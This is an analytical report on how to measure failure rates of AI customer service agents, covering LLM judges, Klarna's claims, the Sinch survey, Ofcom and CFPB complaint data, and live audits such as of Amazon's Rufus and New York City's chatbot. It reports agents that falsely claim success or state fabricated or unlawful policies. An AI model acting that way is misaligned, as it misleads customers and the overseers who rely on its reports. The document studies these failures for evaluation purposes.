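LLM judges seem to miss false successes partly because they treat confident language as evidence of success. Three judges scored failed conversations from 0 to 1 for how likely the agent was to have failed. Their scores were 0.27 to 0.36 points higher when the agent admitted a problem than when it claimed success. A company that relies on such a judge will therefore tend to miss failures in which the agent claims success, which are also the ones customers are least likely to notice.

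Confident language seems to explain only part of the problem. Hiding the closing message raised the best judge's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing. When Advani removed everything the agent had written and left only the customer's requests and the tool outputs, the judge scored 0.61. Judges also did badly on a separate set of coding agents that wrote no closing message, where they seemed to treat long sequences of actions as a sign of success even if none of the actions changed anything. Giving a judge the tool log may therefore not be enough.

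### Klarna's claims and its change of course

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is perhaps the best-known company to have promoted its agent heavily and then partly changed course. According to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), the company said its agent was doing the work of 700 staff and had cut the average resolution time from 11 minutes to two. In May 2025, a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive (2025) that the agent handled two-thirds of customer inquiries, had improved response times by 82% and had reduced repeat issues by 25%. By November, Klarna was claiming that the agent did the work of 853 staff, had saved $60 million and kept customer satisfaction "on-par" with that of human staff.

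None of these figures is a failure rate. The number of staff replaced appears to be based on volume. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski, quoted by OODA Loop, said the agent handled about 1.3 million errands a month, equivalent to the work of about 800 people. That is roughly 1,600 errands per person, and the total includes wrong answers as well as right ones. The 82% improvement in response times is probably the same result as the fall from 11 minutes to two, which is also a reduction of 82%.

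The claim about repeat issues is more relevant, but it is impossible to interpret without a starting rate. A 25% reduction could mean a fall from 40% to 30%, or from 4% to 3%. Repeat issues would also fall if customers gave up. Equal satisfaction may reflect the AI getting easier questions. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that many of Klarna's inquiries are simple and repetitive, and that the more nuanced ones go to human staff.

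In a May 2025 interview with Bloomberg, quoted by Finextra, Siemiatkowski admitted that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began hiring customer service workers again, although Fortune (2025) reported that the pilot had just two freelancers at that point. In September, Siemiatkowski told Reuters that the company had "over indexed a little bit" on using AI to cut costs. But according to OODA Loop, he also disputed reports that Klarna was retreating from AI, saying that it was giving AI more work and hiring people for higher-end conversations that it had previously outsourced.

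This is evidence that service got worse in some respects, but it does not show how often the agent failed. Leggett said customers complained that the agent gave generic answers and could not deal with complicated questions. The technology writer Gergely Orosz, who had tested the agent the year before, found that it recited documents and quickly passed him to human staff, though he praised it for not hallucinating. An agent like that might rarely invent policies but still frustrate many customers. His experience is hard to reconcile with the claim that the agent handled two-thirds of inquiries, unless most customers ask easier questions than he did or "handled" includes conversations that staff finished.

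The savings also depend on an estimate of what Klarna would otherwise have spent. Its customer service and operations costs rose 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later. Revenue grew 26% over the same period, so the agent may still have saved money. Klarna first sold shares to the public in September 2025, which gave it a strong interest in presenting the agent as a success.

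### The Sinch survey of withdrawn agents

Sinch, which sells messaging and telephone services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries for *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), whose early findings appeared in May. It found that 74% of organisations that had deployed an AI agent to communicate with customers had shut one down or rolled it back.

Headlines that apply the 74% to all companies probably overstate how many have withdrawn an agent. Only 62% of respondents, about 1,570 people, had an agent in production. If 74% of those had withdrawn one, that would be about 1,160 respondents, or 46% of everyone surveyed. Sinch is not entirely consistent about which group the 74% covers, since it also gives a figure of 75% for organisations already in production. Some respondents may have withdrawn their only agent and no longer have one in use.

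Whichever group is right, this figure is the share of organisations that have ever withdrawn an agent, so it depends heavily on how many agents each organisation has and how long it has used them. If each agent had an independent 20% chance of ever being withdrawn, an organisation with six agents would have a 74% chance of withdrawing at least one. The survey also does not count conversations. One company might withdraw an agent after a single serious data leak in a million conversations, while another might keep an agent because nobody has noticed that it wrongly denies 3% of valid refund claims.

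The reasons for withdrawal do not match the main customer service failures well either. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* lists exposure of customer data (31%), hallucinations or risks to the brand (22%) and a lack of auditability (16%). Fabricated policies would presumably count as hallucinations, but wrongful refund denials and escalation failures have no category. A company may also withdraw an agent for lack of auditability without knowing of any customer who received a wrong answer.

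The answers also varied by role and country. Among technical leaders, 77% reported withdrawals, compared with 69% of business leaders. The share was 90% in France. Sinch found that 63% of respondents in North America had withdrawn an agent, while 38% in the UK reported no withdrawals. These gaps could reflect differences in reliability, but also in regulation, the number of agents in use or how respondents understood "rollback".

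The most surprising result is that 81% of organisations with "fully mature" guardrails had withdrawn an agent. If every organisation that detects a serious failure withdraws the agent, better detection could produce this figure even if the organisations with mature guardrails had fewer failures than others.

| Guardrails | Had a serious failure | Detected it, if they had one | Withdrew an agent |
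|---|---|---|---|
| Fully mature | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Less mature | 95% | 75% | 71% |

In this invented example, the organisations with mature guardrails have fewer serious failures but more withdrawals. Other explanations are plausible. Careful organisations may withdraw an agent over a smaller problem, and some may have built their guardrails because of an earlier withdrawal. Respondents also rated the maturity of their own guardrails. The survey cannot separate these explanations because it did not independently measure how often the agents failed.

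Sinch offers the detection explanation, but it also argues that governance can't be the solution because otherwise the most mature teams would withdraw fewer agents. That argument fails if the detection explanation is right, since withdrawals would then be a poor guide to how many failures governance prevents. Sinch instead recommends better communications infrastructure, which it sells. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between respondents' satisfaction with their infrastructure and their confidence in their AI deployment. But Sinch also reports that 90% of decision-makers feel confident about their agents and that confidence isn't associated with fewer failures, so the correlation is little help in judging which agents work.

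## What complaint data show

Complaints to regulators are a useful check on the figures companies choose to publish about their agents, because companies can't choose which customers complain. But complaint data can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since most failures never lead to a complaint and those that do are not a random sample.

### From a failure to a complaint

A regulator will record a failure as a complaint about an AI agent only if the customer notices it, complains to someone outside the company, chooses that regulator and mentions the agent. If an agent failed 10,000 times, the number of recorded complaints would depend on the share of failures that made it through each of these steps.

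| Step | Share that continues | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails | | 10,000 |
| The customer notices | 40% | 4,000 |
| The customer complains to an outside body | 25% | 1,000 |
| The customer chooses this regulator | 20% | 200 |
| The complaint mentions the agent | 20% | 40 |

Only 5% of the failures that customers notice reach this regulator, which can link 40 of the 200 complaints to an agent. Each of the 40 stands for 250 failures. In general,

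complaints = F × n × c × b × m,

where F is the number of failures and n, c, b and m are the four shares in the table. Someone who knew all four could work back from the complaints to F.

Nobody seems to have measured these shares for customer service agents, and guesses give too wide a range to be useful. If customers notice 20% to 60% of failures, report 1% to 10% of those to the regulator, and mention the agent in 10% to 40% of their complaints, then 40 complaints could come from anywhere between about 1,700 and 200,000 failures. Converting even a good estimate of F into a failure rate would also require the number of conversations the agent handled, which the regulator doesn't know.

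The share of failures that lead to complaints also varies by the kind of failure. Nearly everyone who asks for a person and doesn't get one will notice, but a customer who hears a fabricated policy usually has no reason to doubt it. Suppose the two failures are equally common, and customers notice 90% of escalation failures and 10% of fabricated policies. If they report the same share of the failures they notice, the regulator will receive nine times as many complaints about escalation.

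### Few complaints about chatbots in UK telecoms

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, publishes the number of complaints it receives each quarter about large telecoms providers, per 100,000 customers. Broadband complaints peaked at 40 in 2011 and fell to six in early 2026, the lowest figure on record, according to Ofcom's *Broadband complaints fall to record low* (2026). By then, providers were using language-model agents to answer customers. The telecoms group BT says AIMEE, its EE brand's chatbot, responds to about 60,000 conversations a week, according to evidence the consumer organisation Which? (2026) gave to Ofcom.

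The trade body Comms Council UK met Ofcom in March 2026. Its response, *Ofcom Call for Views* (2026), reports that Ofcom had not yet seen significant volumes of complaints specifically about chatbots and their hallucinations. This is a second-hand account from an organisation that opposes new AI rules for now.

The falling total is weak evidence about agents, because the fall began long before language-model agents existed. Other events also affect the total, which rose in the last quarter of 2025. Ofcom's *Latest telecoms and pay-TV complaints revealed* lists unexpected price rises for some mobile customers as a main cause. In Australia, telecoms complaints have risen again, and academics interviewed for AAP's *complaints rise again as telcos frustrate customers* criticised chatbots, but that rise is at least as hard to attribute to agents as the British fall.

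There may be few complaints about chatbots because failures are rare, or because chatbots have little authority to make the decisions that customers complain about. Comms Council UK's members are widely cautious about letting AI make binding decisions on contracts, complaints, disconnections or compensation. Which? found that telecoms chatbots did not appear able to process refunds, and that providers probably direct customers with billing requests to phone staff. A chatbot that has no power over refunds cannot formally refuse one, but it can still discourage a customer from asking.

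Providers' compensation payments fell from £67 million in 2023 to £63 million in 2024, which Ofcom also sees as a sign that fewer things are going wrong in general. But those payments cover problems such as long outages and delays in starting new services, not wrong answers.

Other evidence suggests that the agents do make mistakes. Some of Comms Council UK's members found that chatbots misinterpreted or oversimplified policies even when drawing on the provider's own website, so they have people review the answers before customers see them. In an example from Which?, a customer asks AIMEE "what type of broadband do I have?" and the chatbot asks whether the customer wants to upgrade or take out a new package.

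BT puts the resolution rate of its chatbot, AIMEE, at about 50%. Which? compares this with the 44% of BT customers whose problems were solved at the first attempt in 2024 across all channels, mostly by telephone. It warns that the two figures come from different sources and measure slightly different things. AIMEE may also receive easier questions. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining customers got a wrong answer and how many the chatbot correctly sent to staff.

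Another possibility is that customers don't report the failures to Ofcom. The regulator cannot act on individual complaints, so customers gain little by writing to it. Ofcom's *How our consumer supervision work protects telecoms customers* shows that those who want a ruling can go to one of two main dispute schemes, CISAS and the Communications Ombudsman, whose results Ofcom publishes separately. Others switch provider, which Ofcom encourages. Comms Council UK also warns that customers may not realise they are dealing with AI, in which case they cannot complain about the AI specifically.

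Complaints about AI agents may be recorded under more general headings. Ofcom's results for April to June 2026 list headings such as "faults, service and provisioning" and "complaints handling", but none for AI. A complaint from someone who could not get past a chatbot might well go under "complaints handling", the biggest source of pay-TV complaints that quarter. Reading a random sample of complaints under that heading would show how many involved an AI agent.

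Ofcom can search the text of at least some complaints. In response to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026), it found 234 complaints since November 2023 that matched a list of AI terms, including "chatbot". The requester asked which platform carried the content and what the content was, so these complaints appear to concern online services, not telecoms providers. For an earlier *Freedom of Information request* (2025) about "ChatGPT", Ofcom found five complaints about broadcasting and eight about online safety. It listed none about telecoms, but an EE customer would have little reason to write "ChatGPT" in a complaint.

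Finally, relatively few people may have used these agents. In an Ofcom survey, 6% of adult internet users said they had used a telecoms company's AI chatbot in the previous 12 months (reported in Jackson, 2026, *Ofcom – 1 in 12 UK adults use AI*). The "1 in 12" in the title also includes people who used other AI services for telecoms matters, such as comparing prices. Actual use of company chatbots may be higher than 6% if some people did not realise the chatbot was AI.

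When few customers use an agent, its failure rate could double without a noticeable change in complaint data. As a rough illustration, suppose a provider has a million broadband customers, and 60,000 of them use its agent once a year, or 15,000 a quarter. If the agent fails 2% of those 15,000, there are 300 failures a quarter. With the invented shares from the table, Ofcom would receive six complaints about those failures, and one or two would mention the agent. If the failure rate doubled to 4%, the provider's total would rise from, say, 6.0 to 6.6 complaints per 100,000 customers. Ofcom could easily overlook that increase, because it treats providers as comparable when their rates differ by less than 1 per 100,000.

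The lack of complaints could be due to low use, customers not reporting problems, or complaints being filed under other headings, even if failures aren't rare. The available data can't show how much each contributes. Comms Council UK argues that the lack of complaints supports monitoring and guidance over immediate new rules, but the lack of complaints is weak evidence for either course.

Ofcom concluded in its initial assessment, *Exploring what impact the adoption of AI could have on the experience* (September 2026), that its current rules give firms enough certainty to innovate responsibly, but that AI is likely to raise new problems soon, for example over transparency, accountability and customers' consent. It promised to act quickly if evidence of harm emerges. Its complaint figures are unlikely to provide that evidence unless Ofcom also records when an AI agent was involved.

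The figures will also become less detailed, because Ofcom is moving from quarterly to twice-yearly reports and dropping pay-TV. If a provider launches an agent in October, the figure for July to December will mix three months before the launch with three months after it.

### Bank chatbots and the US complaint database

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) collects complaints about banks, lenders and credit reporting companies. Unlike Ofcom, it sends complaints to the companies for a response and publishes many of them in a searchable database, including the customer's description of what happened if the customer agrees.

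CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) drew on customer complaints. All ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots, and an estimated 37% of the population had dealt with one in 2022. One credit card customer, trying to pay on the due date, wrote that "the virtual assistant kept sending me in circles" and expected a late fee. Another person was being pursued for a debt they said they did not owe and could not get past a chatbot that kept telling them to log in to an account they did not have.

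In the most revealing complaint, a chat agent told a customer that it would open a dispute over a transaction and that a provisional credit would arrive within 48 hours. No dispute appeared. A second agent confirmed that the first had not opened one and made the same promise. After another 48 hours, the customer was talking to a third agent. This looks like two false successes in a row, but the customer's account doesn't establish whether the agents were AI or human staff.

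These stories show how customers can lose time and money when they cannot get help. The CFPB chose them to illustrate problems, so they can't show how often this happens. They are also poor evidence of how today's language-model agents behave, because they date from 2020 to early 2023, when much of the industry still used scripted chatbots.

Conversations also far outnumber complaints. By October 2022, Bank of America's assistant, Erica, was handling nearly 1.5 million interactions a day. If an assistant with that much traffic failed in 0.1% of interactions, it would fail about 550,000 times a year, five times the number of complaints the CFPB received about checking and savings accounts at all banks in 2025.

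The CFPB received about 6.6 million complaints that year, twice as many as in 2024 and almost 19 times as many as in 2019, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). Credit reporting accounted for 88% of the complaints, so the increase is not evidence that bank agents are getting worse. About 114,000 complaints concerned credit cards and about 104,000 concerned checking or savings accounts, together just over 3% of the total.

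AI may have contributed to the increase in a different way. The CFPB argues that language models and autonomous software help "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints, but it does not estimate how many complaints came from such tools. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints because they suspected the consumer of fraud. One credit reporting company made more than 90% of those returns, so the total may reflect that company's methods as much as the complaints themselves.

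AI also makes it easier for honest customers to complain. In Ofcom's survey, 2% of adult internet users had used an AI service to make a telecoms complaint in the previous year. As this becomes more common, complaints can rise without any increase in failures.

A complaint also doesn't prove that the company did anything wrong. Companies closed 83% of the complaints about checking and savings accounts with only an explanation, and 10% with money for the customer. The share of justified complaints could be higher or lower than 10%, because a company may reject a valid claim or pay a customer out of goodwill.

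### How a new form breaks a trend

On 4 February 2026, the CFPB added pages of warnings to its complaint form. They tell consumers to dispute an error with a credit reporting company before filing a complaint about that company. Consumers must also attest that their complaint is true and provide identifying information, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*. The CFPB was also considering two-factor authentication and limits on the number of complaints from one telephone number or internet address.

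Joann Needleman, a financial regulation lawyer, told National Mortgage News that real disputes were getting lost among boilerplate duplicates. Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, thought that additional authentication would deter legitimate complaints but do little to reduce frivolous ones. A limit on complaints per internet address, for example, could block people who complain from a library or a shelter. Both could be right, since a hurdle can stop spurious complaints and also discourage genuine ones.

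The new form complicates measurement because it changes the share of customers who complain. Suppose a bank's failures rise by 20%, while the form deters 30% of the customers who would have complained. Complaints will then fall by 16%, since 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. Anyone who saw the trend without knowing about the form would conclude that the bank had improved.

The effect also varies between products, because the instruction to dispute an error before complaining applies to credit reporting. If it halved those complaints and left all others unchanged, the CFPB's total would fall by 44%, although nothing had changed for bank customers. A fair comparison of 2025 with 2026 therefore has to be made product by product, and even then the attestation may have deterred some people with complaints about banks.

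A temporary fault can also distort the figures. *Generative complaints*, an analysis of complaints to UK ombudsmen, attributes a mid-2023 jump in the Pensions Ombudsman's figures to a rush of complaints when its online form came back after an outage.

### Whether anyone records that AI was involved

Erie Meyer, a former chief technologist at the CFPB, counted at least 176 federal and state agencies that take consumer complaints in the United States. According to *Complaints.gov* (Meyer, 2025), each has its own form and definitions, and only the CFPB has a public database of individual complaints. Complaints about an AI agent's failures can therefore be scattered across many agencies without any of them seeing a pattern. Some disputes also go to private arbitration and never reach an agency.

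Meyer found that in 2023 no consumer complaint form in the country specifically asked about AI. If that is right, the forms for airline, telephone and bank customers all lacked such a question. Meyer found accounts of people stuck with automated systems by searching the CFPB's database for the word "human". In a complaint from August 2025, a customer described trying 19 times over two days to reach someone who could solve the problem.

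That search is good for finding stories but not for counting them, because it misses complaints that describe asking for a person in other words and picks up complaints about older telephone menus, including, it seems, the voice system in the August complaint. Nobody seems to have published a systematic search of complaint texts for failures by AI agents. A researcher could do one with the CFPB's database by searching for a wide range of terms, including the names of banks' assistants, and then reading random samples of both the matches and the remaining complaints. This would show what share of complaints describe an agent, but not how often the agents fail.

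Adding a question about AI to the form would help, but customers often can't answer it. The CFPB already has companies choose a response category for each complaint, and they respond to more than 99% of complaints on time. It could also have them state whether an AI agent dealt with the customer before the complaint, which they usually know. Companies might misreport this, but the CFPB could check their answers against their logs.

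### What complaints are good for

Complaints are most useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody was looking for. A single credible complaint suggests that a failure is possible, and the company can search its records for similar cases. For example, if a customer complains that an AI agent promised to open a dispute but the dispute never appeared, the bank can check whether every such promise has a matching entry in its disputes system.

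Complaint rates can also help compare similar firms, provided their customers are about equally likely to notice failures and complain. Even then, it is hard to attribute a difference in complaint rates to an AI agent. In Ofcom's figures for the second quarter of 2026, EE was among the most complained-about broadband providers but among the least complained-about mobile providers. If EE's chatbot, AIMEE, serves both groups of customers, as seems likely, something else probably explains most of the gap.

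Comparing complaints before and after a launch is more informative, especially if a similar company that did not launch an agent serves as a comparison. Suppose monthly complaints about one bank rise from 200 to 260 after it introduces an agent, while complaints about a similar bank without one rise from 200 to 210. Complaints grew by a factor of 1.30 at the first bank and 1.05 at the second. The ratio of these factors is 1.24, so the launch may have increased complaints by about 24%. A change to the complaint form would not affect this estimate if it deterred the same share of complaints at both banks.

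With only one month before and one month after the launch, the 95% interval runs from a fall of 5% to a rise of 62%, even if the complaints are independent. If the same monthly averages held for six months before and after, the interval would narrow to a rise of 11% to 38%.

The comparison measures complaints, though, and an agent can also change how many failures customers notice. Suppose a company's human staff made 1,000 errors a month and customers noticed 60% of them. The agent that replaces the staff makes 1,500 errors a month but explains its decisions so confidently that customers notice only 30%. The number of noticed errors falls from 600 to 450, so complaints would probably fall by a quarter even though errors rose by half.

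## Audits of live agents by test customers

Test customers know the right answer before they ask a live agent a question, so audits, unlike complaint data, do not depend on customers noticing failures. Testers also know how many questions they asked, so they can calculate a failure rate. But that rate applies to their own questions, which may be quite unlike the ones real customers ask.

### How to design an audit

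A consumer organisation comparing how accurately the agents of 20 online shops describe their returns policies should choose the shops by a rule set in advance, such as the 20 with the highest sales. Picking shops with bad reputations would make agents in general look worse than they are. The organisation also needs to find out what kind of agent each shop uses, because an average over scripted chatbots and language-model agents would not describe either kind accurately. Williams reports in *Parloa study finds big firms make customer contact hard* (2026) that when Parloa, a company that sells AI agents, tested the customer service of large companies, 92.5% of the chatbots it could classify were mainly rule-based.

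The testers then write questions from each shop's published terms and save dated copies of the pages. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, describe a similar procedure and consider questions from real users best. They suggest that auditors who can't get those use the sample questions that companies publish to show customers what to ask. These may be unusually easy, since a company is unlikely to publish a question its agent gets wrong.

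Before anyone contacts an agent, two people should independently write down what a correct reply to each question must contain and must avoid, as in a handling contract. If they disagree because the shop's terms are ambiguous, the testers should drop the question or report it separately. Writing these requirements first matters because a fluent reply can persuade a scorer to accept the agent's interpretation of an unclear rule.

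Each question needs several wordings. One tester might ask, "Can I return opened headphones?" Another might write that they opened the headphones, hate the sound and want to send them back. Testers can also vary how they behave as customers. For example, some might accept the first reply while others ask for the reason.

Repeating a question shows whether the agent answers it consistently, but new questions usually do more for the precision of the overall rate. If testers ask m questions k times each, and the agent fails question i with probability p_i, the variance of the measured failure rate is

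Var(p_i)/m + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(mk),

where Var and E are the variance and average across questions. More repeats shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent always fails one question in ten and fails each of the others one time in nine, for an overall rate of 20%. Asking 30 questions once gives a 95% margin of about 14 percentage points either way. Asking each of them three times reduces the margin to 11 points, while asking 90 different questions once reduces it to 8.

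The scorers should see the question, the prepared answer and the agent's reply, but not the shop's name. They should score accuracy and completeness separately. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in its test calls to tax staff that 56% of answers about benefits were accurate but only 33% were complete. The organisation should publish each shop's result with the date, the number of questions and a confidence interval. With 30 questions per shop, the difference between three wrong answers and six could easily be due to chance.

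### What outsiders can test

| Failure | Can outsiders test for it? | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated policy | Yes | The company's published terms |
| No disclosure that the customer is dealing with AI | Yes | The opening of a conversation |
| No route to human staff | Yes | A timed request for a person |
| Wrongful refund denial | Only with real orders | Test purchases, or customers with genuine claims |
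| False success | Only with real orders | The order and a card statement |

Regulators could use the simpler tests for enforcement. Under New York City's proposed rules, for example, an inspector could use one conversation to check for both disclosure and a route to human staff.

Leaving out questions about customers' own orders can distort an audit's results. The Auditor General of Canada used test calls for general tax questions and recorded conversations for questions about callers' own accounts, and found that staff were much more accurate on the account questions. Test calls alone would have covered only the general questions, where staff did worse. An AI agent could instead be less accurate on questions about a customer's order, because it has to find the right record and use its tools correctly.

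Test purchases could fill some of this gap. A tester buys a kettle, notes when the courier delivers it, leaves it unopened and asks for a refund on day 20 of a 30-day returns period. Because the tester controlled the facts, nobody has to reconstruct them later. Another tester asks on day 45, to see whether the agent also grants refunds the shop does not owe. Both then check their card statements to see whether any promised refund arrives.

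Measuring a rare failure takes many purchases. If a shop's agent wrongly denies 3% of valid claims, there is a 54% chance that 20 test claims will produce no denials. At the same denial rate, 20 claims at each of 20 shops would produce about 12 denials out of 400, giving a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2% for the rate. Test purchases are therefore better for measuring the average across a group of shops than for ranking them. If each product cost $40, the auditor would need $16,000 to buy them, but would get most of that back if the shops paid the refunds they owed.

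Testers also can't honestly say that a working kettle arrived broken, so test purchases mostly cover returns by customers who changed their minds. To test how the agent handles claims about faulty goods, the organisation could recruit real customers who agree to share their orders, photographs and conversations. It should sign them up when they buy, because an appeal for people with refund problems would attract those who had already lost a dispute.

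### Cost, consent and detection

Audits are slow when people ask the questions. If testers put 30 questions to each of 20 shops, using three wordings of each question and asking each wording three times, they need 5,400 conversations. At three minutes each, these take 270 hours, not counting the time to score the replies. Telephone tests can take far longer. The Canadian auditors' calls averaged 50 minutes, including 33 minutes of waiting for a person. At that rate, 5,400 calls would take 4,500 hours.

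Using software to pose as customers is cheaper than using people but can change the result. In Parloa's telephone tests, AI callers often got stuck at touch-tone menus and security checks designed for people. A human caller might have got through, so the AI callers caused some of those failures.

A company's terms of service may also forbid automated queries. Harvey and colleagues typed their questions into Amazon's app by hand and believe they broke no terms of use. Liu and colleagues, who developed the handling contract, set strict rules for testing live chatbots. Testers must use public or authorised services, respect posted terms and query limits, submit no real personal data, and trigger no transactions. The last rule would exclude test purchases, so anyone who wants to measure refund denials needs a different protocol and probably legal advice.

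Test customers deceive the company about who they are. This does little harm when they ask an AI agent about a returns period, but a test of access to human staff takes up an employee's time and lengthens the queue. Testers can reduce the harm by calling at quiet times and ending the call once someone answers, but they then can't tell whether the employee had the authority to help.

The company may notice the test. Thirty questions about returns from a new account with no purchases look unusual, especially if they all arrive in one afternoon. To get a better score, the company could send such customers to a stronger model or to its staff. An automatic abuse filter might instead block the testers and make the agent look worse than it is. Spreading the questions across several weeks, people and devices makes detection less likely. Comparing the replies with those that ordinary customers receive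 to the same questions would help reveal special treatment.

Companies can also correct the answers to published questions without improving the agent. Auditors can keep their questions secret to prevent this, but then others can't check whether the questions were fair. The Western Standard reported that the Canadian Auditor General's office refused to release the questions behind its 167 calls, although an earlier auditor had released similar information. The responsible minister later disputed the findings on accuracy, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Secretary of State for CRA pushes back against auditor general's findings* (2025). Auditors could publish a random half of their questions, keep the rest secret, and later repeat the test with both halves. If a company's score improved only on the published half, the company had probably corrected those answers and little else.

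### A live test across dialects

Harvey and colleagues tried their method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, which answers questions about products and can direct customers to their orders. They started with questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked. To rewrite these in five dialects, including African American, Indian and Singaporean English, they used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists. They also removed capital letters and punctuation and added typing errors, which gave 720 prompts in all. They used a new account and cleared the chat history after each prompt. They submitted each prompt only once, because Rufus had consistently given the same response when they repeated one.

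Rufus gave significantly more incorrect responses to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English. It got 6 of 108 questions about a particular product wrong (6%) when they included the verb "to be", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?". When otherwise identical questions omitted the verb, as African American and Singaporean English often do, it got 25 of 36 wrong (69%), searching for other products instead of answering.

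An audit written entirely in standard English would miss this failure. If one customer in ten left out the verb, the failure rate on such questions would be about 12%, twice the rate the audit would report. Most of the additional errors would affect these customers, which is a good reason to publish results by type of customer as well as by company.

The test has limits. A program wrote the dialect prompts, and Harvey and colleagues warn that these prompts can show bias against text in a dialect but not directly against its speakers. For product questions, the researchers counted a reply as correct if it pointed to relevant text on the product page, without checking whether that text was true. Rufus is also mainly a shopping assistant, and the test did not cover refund decisions.

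### Testing the real agent or a copy

Instead of typing questions into an agent by hand, auditors can build a copy of it and use a program to send the copy thousands of questions. To make the copy, they give a publicly available language model the instructions that the company is thought to use. Harvey and colleagues copied Amazon's Rufus by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instructions they had found online, then sent the copy 1,620 prompts. They could not confirm that the instructions were genuine, and Amazon built Rufus on its own model.

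On identical prompts, the copy and the real Rufus agreed more than 90% of the time on whether to express unsureness, which meant asking for clarification or saying that information was unavailable. This agreement is weaker evidence that the two behave alike if unsureness was rare, because two unrelated chatbots that each expressed it in a random 5% of replies would agree 90.5% of the time. The researchers could not compare correctness because the copy had no access to Amazon's product pages.

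They recommend testing a copy only when auditors know the agent's underlying model and instructions and can account for any separate safeguards. Even then, auditors should ask the real agent some of the same questions and compare the replies. To test refunds, a copy would also need the company's order records and tools, which outsiders rarely have.

A company can easily dismiss test results that do not come from its public service. When the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested general AI assistants through a channel for software developers, Google objected that the models were out of date and that most people do not use them this way. Google also said it had retested the same false claims on the public website and that its assistant consistently debunked them. Google ran that retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the result does not show what users would have seen earlier.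 Testing the public service from the start and saving a dated record of each conversation would have avoided much of the dispute.

### New York City's business chatbot

Journalists can find errors in a live language-model agent without a formal study design, as an early test in New York City showed. The city launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, reporters from the technology news site The Markup asked it about housing, employment and consumer law. It answered that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take workers' tips, and restaurants could refuse cash. All three answers were wrong, apart from some narrow exceptions, according to *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law By This NYC AI Chatbot*. The reporters found similar errors when they asked in other languages.

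Neither The Markup nor the city reported a failure rate for the chatbot. The Markup did not publish how many questions it asked or what share of the answers was wrong. The city replied that the chatbot had already given thousands of people accurate answers, but it did not say how many had received inaccurate ones.

The reporters did repeat one question, whether landlords had to accept housing vouchers. Ten staff members asked it, and all ten got the wrong answer. Even that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a chatbot that answers the question correctly up to 26% of the time. Another reporter had received the right answer at some point, so a single correct reply would have been a poor reason to mark the question as passed.

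The city soon added stronger warnings to the chatbot's page. When The Markup asked the chatbot a reader's question about withholding rent twice, word for word, both replies were very different from the one the reader had received. The reporters suspected that the city was changing the system (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024), but random variation could also explain the difference. Auditors can help separate the two by asking the same small set of questions several times every day. If the mix of answers changes suddenly and stays changed, an update is the more likely cause.

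Over time, the city improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. A repeat audit would therefore have needed to count refusals as well as wrong answers. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said cutting it could save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). A member of his transition team had seen the investigation and suggested the cut. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first report.

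### Three municipal chatbots in 2026

Liu and colleagues measured an error rate for live public chatbots. They collected the published policies and instructions for three U.S. city assistants and used them to write 30 questions for each assistant. Every question involved several rules at once. They then put the questions to the live services and scored each reply against its handling contract.

| Assistant | Replies judged wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
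|---|---|---|---|
| Tampa's ASK TAMI | 13 of 30 | 43.3% | 27% to 61% |
| Denver's Sunny | 15 of 30 | 50.0% | 33% to 67% |
| Seabrook's Ask Sunny | 16 of 30 | 53.3% | 36% to 70% |
| All three | 44 of 90 | 48.9% | 39% to 59% |

The differences between the cities are far too small to rank them. Even the overall interval is probably too narrow, because the researchers wrote the 90 questions from only 22 combinations of rules. An assistant that mishandles one combination is likely to fail several questions based on it. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between questions that share a combination, the interval would widen to about 35% to 63%.

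The estimated error rate of 49% may be too low. The probe used the same judging procedure as the main COPAL tests, in which the LLM judge missed 30% of errors and wrongly flagged 5% of correct replies. If the judge made mistakes at the same rates here, the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the estimate to about 68%. But the assistants may also have had unpublished instructions, so a reply that breaks a published rule as the researchers understood it could be what the city told its assistant to say.

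Liu and colleagues ran the probe to test whether their method works on live systems. It found many errors, but it uses deliberately hard questions, which in the laboratory had produced about eight times the error rate of plainer ones. They warn that the result does not represent the error rate in real users' conversations or across municipal chatbots.

### Correcting for hard questions

An audit can include hard questions without overstating the failure rate if it gives each type of question the weight it has in real traffic. The calculation is the same as for a stratified sample of conversations. Suppose an audit of a shop's agent produces these results:

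| Type of question | Share of audit | Share of customers' questions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | 20% | 80% | 3% |
| Several rules that do not conflict | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Several rules that limit each other | 50% | 5% | 49% |

The agent fails 28.7% of the audit questions. Weighted by what customers ask, its failure rate is

0.80 × 3% + 0.15 × 12% + 0.05 × 49% = 6.7%.

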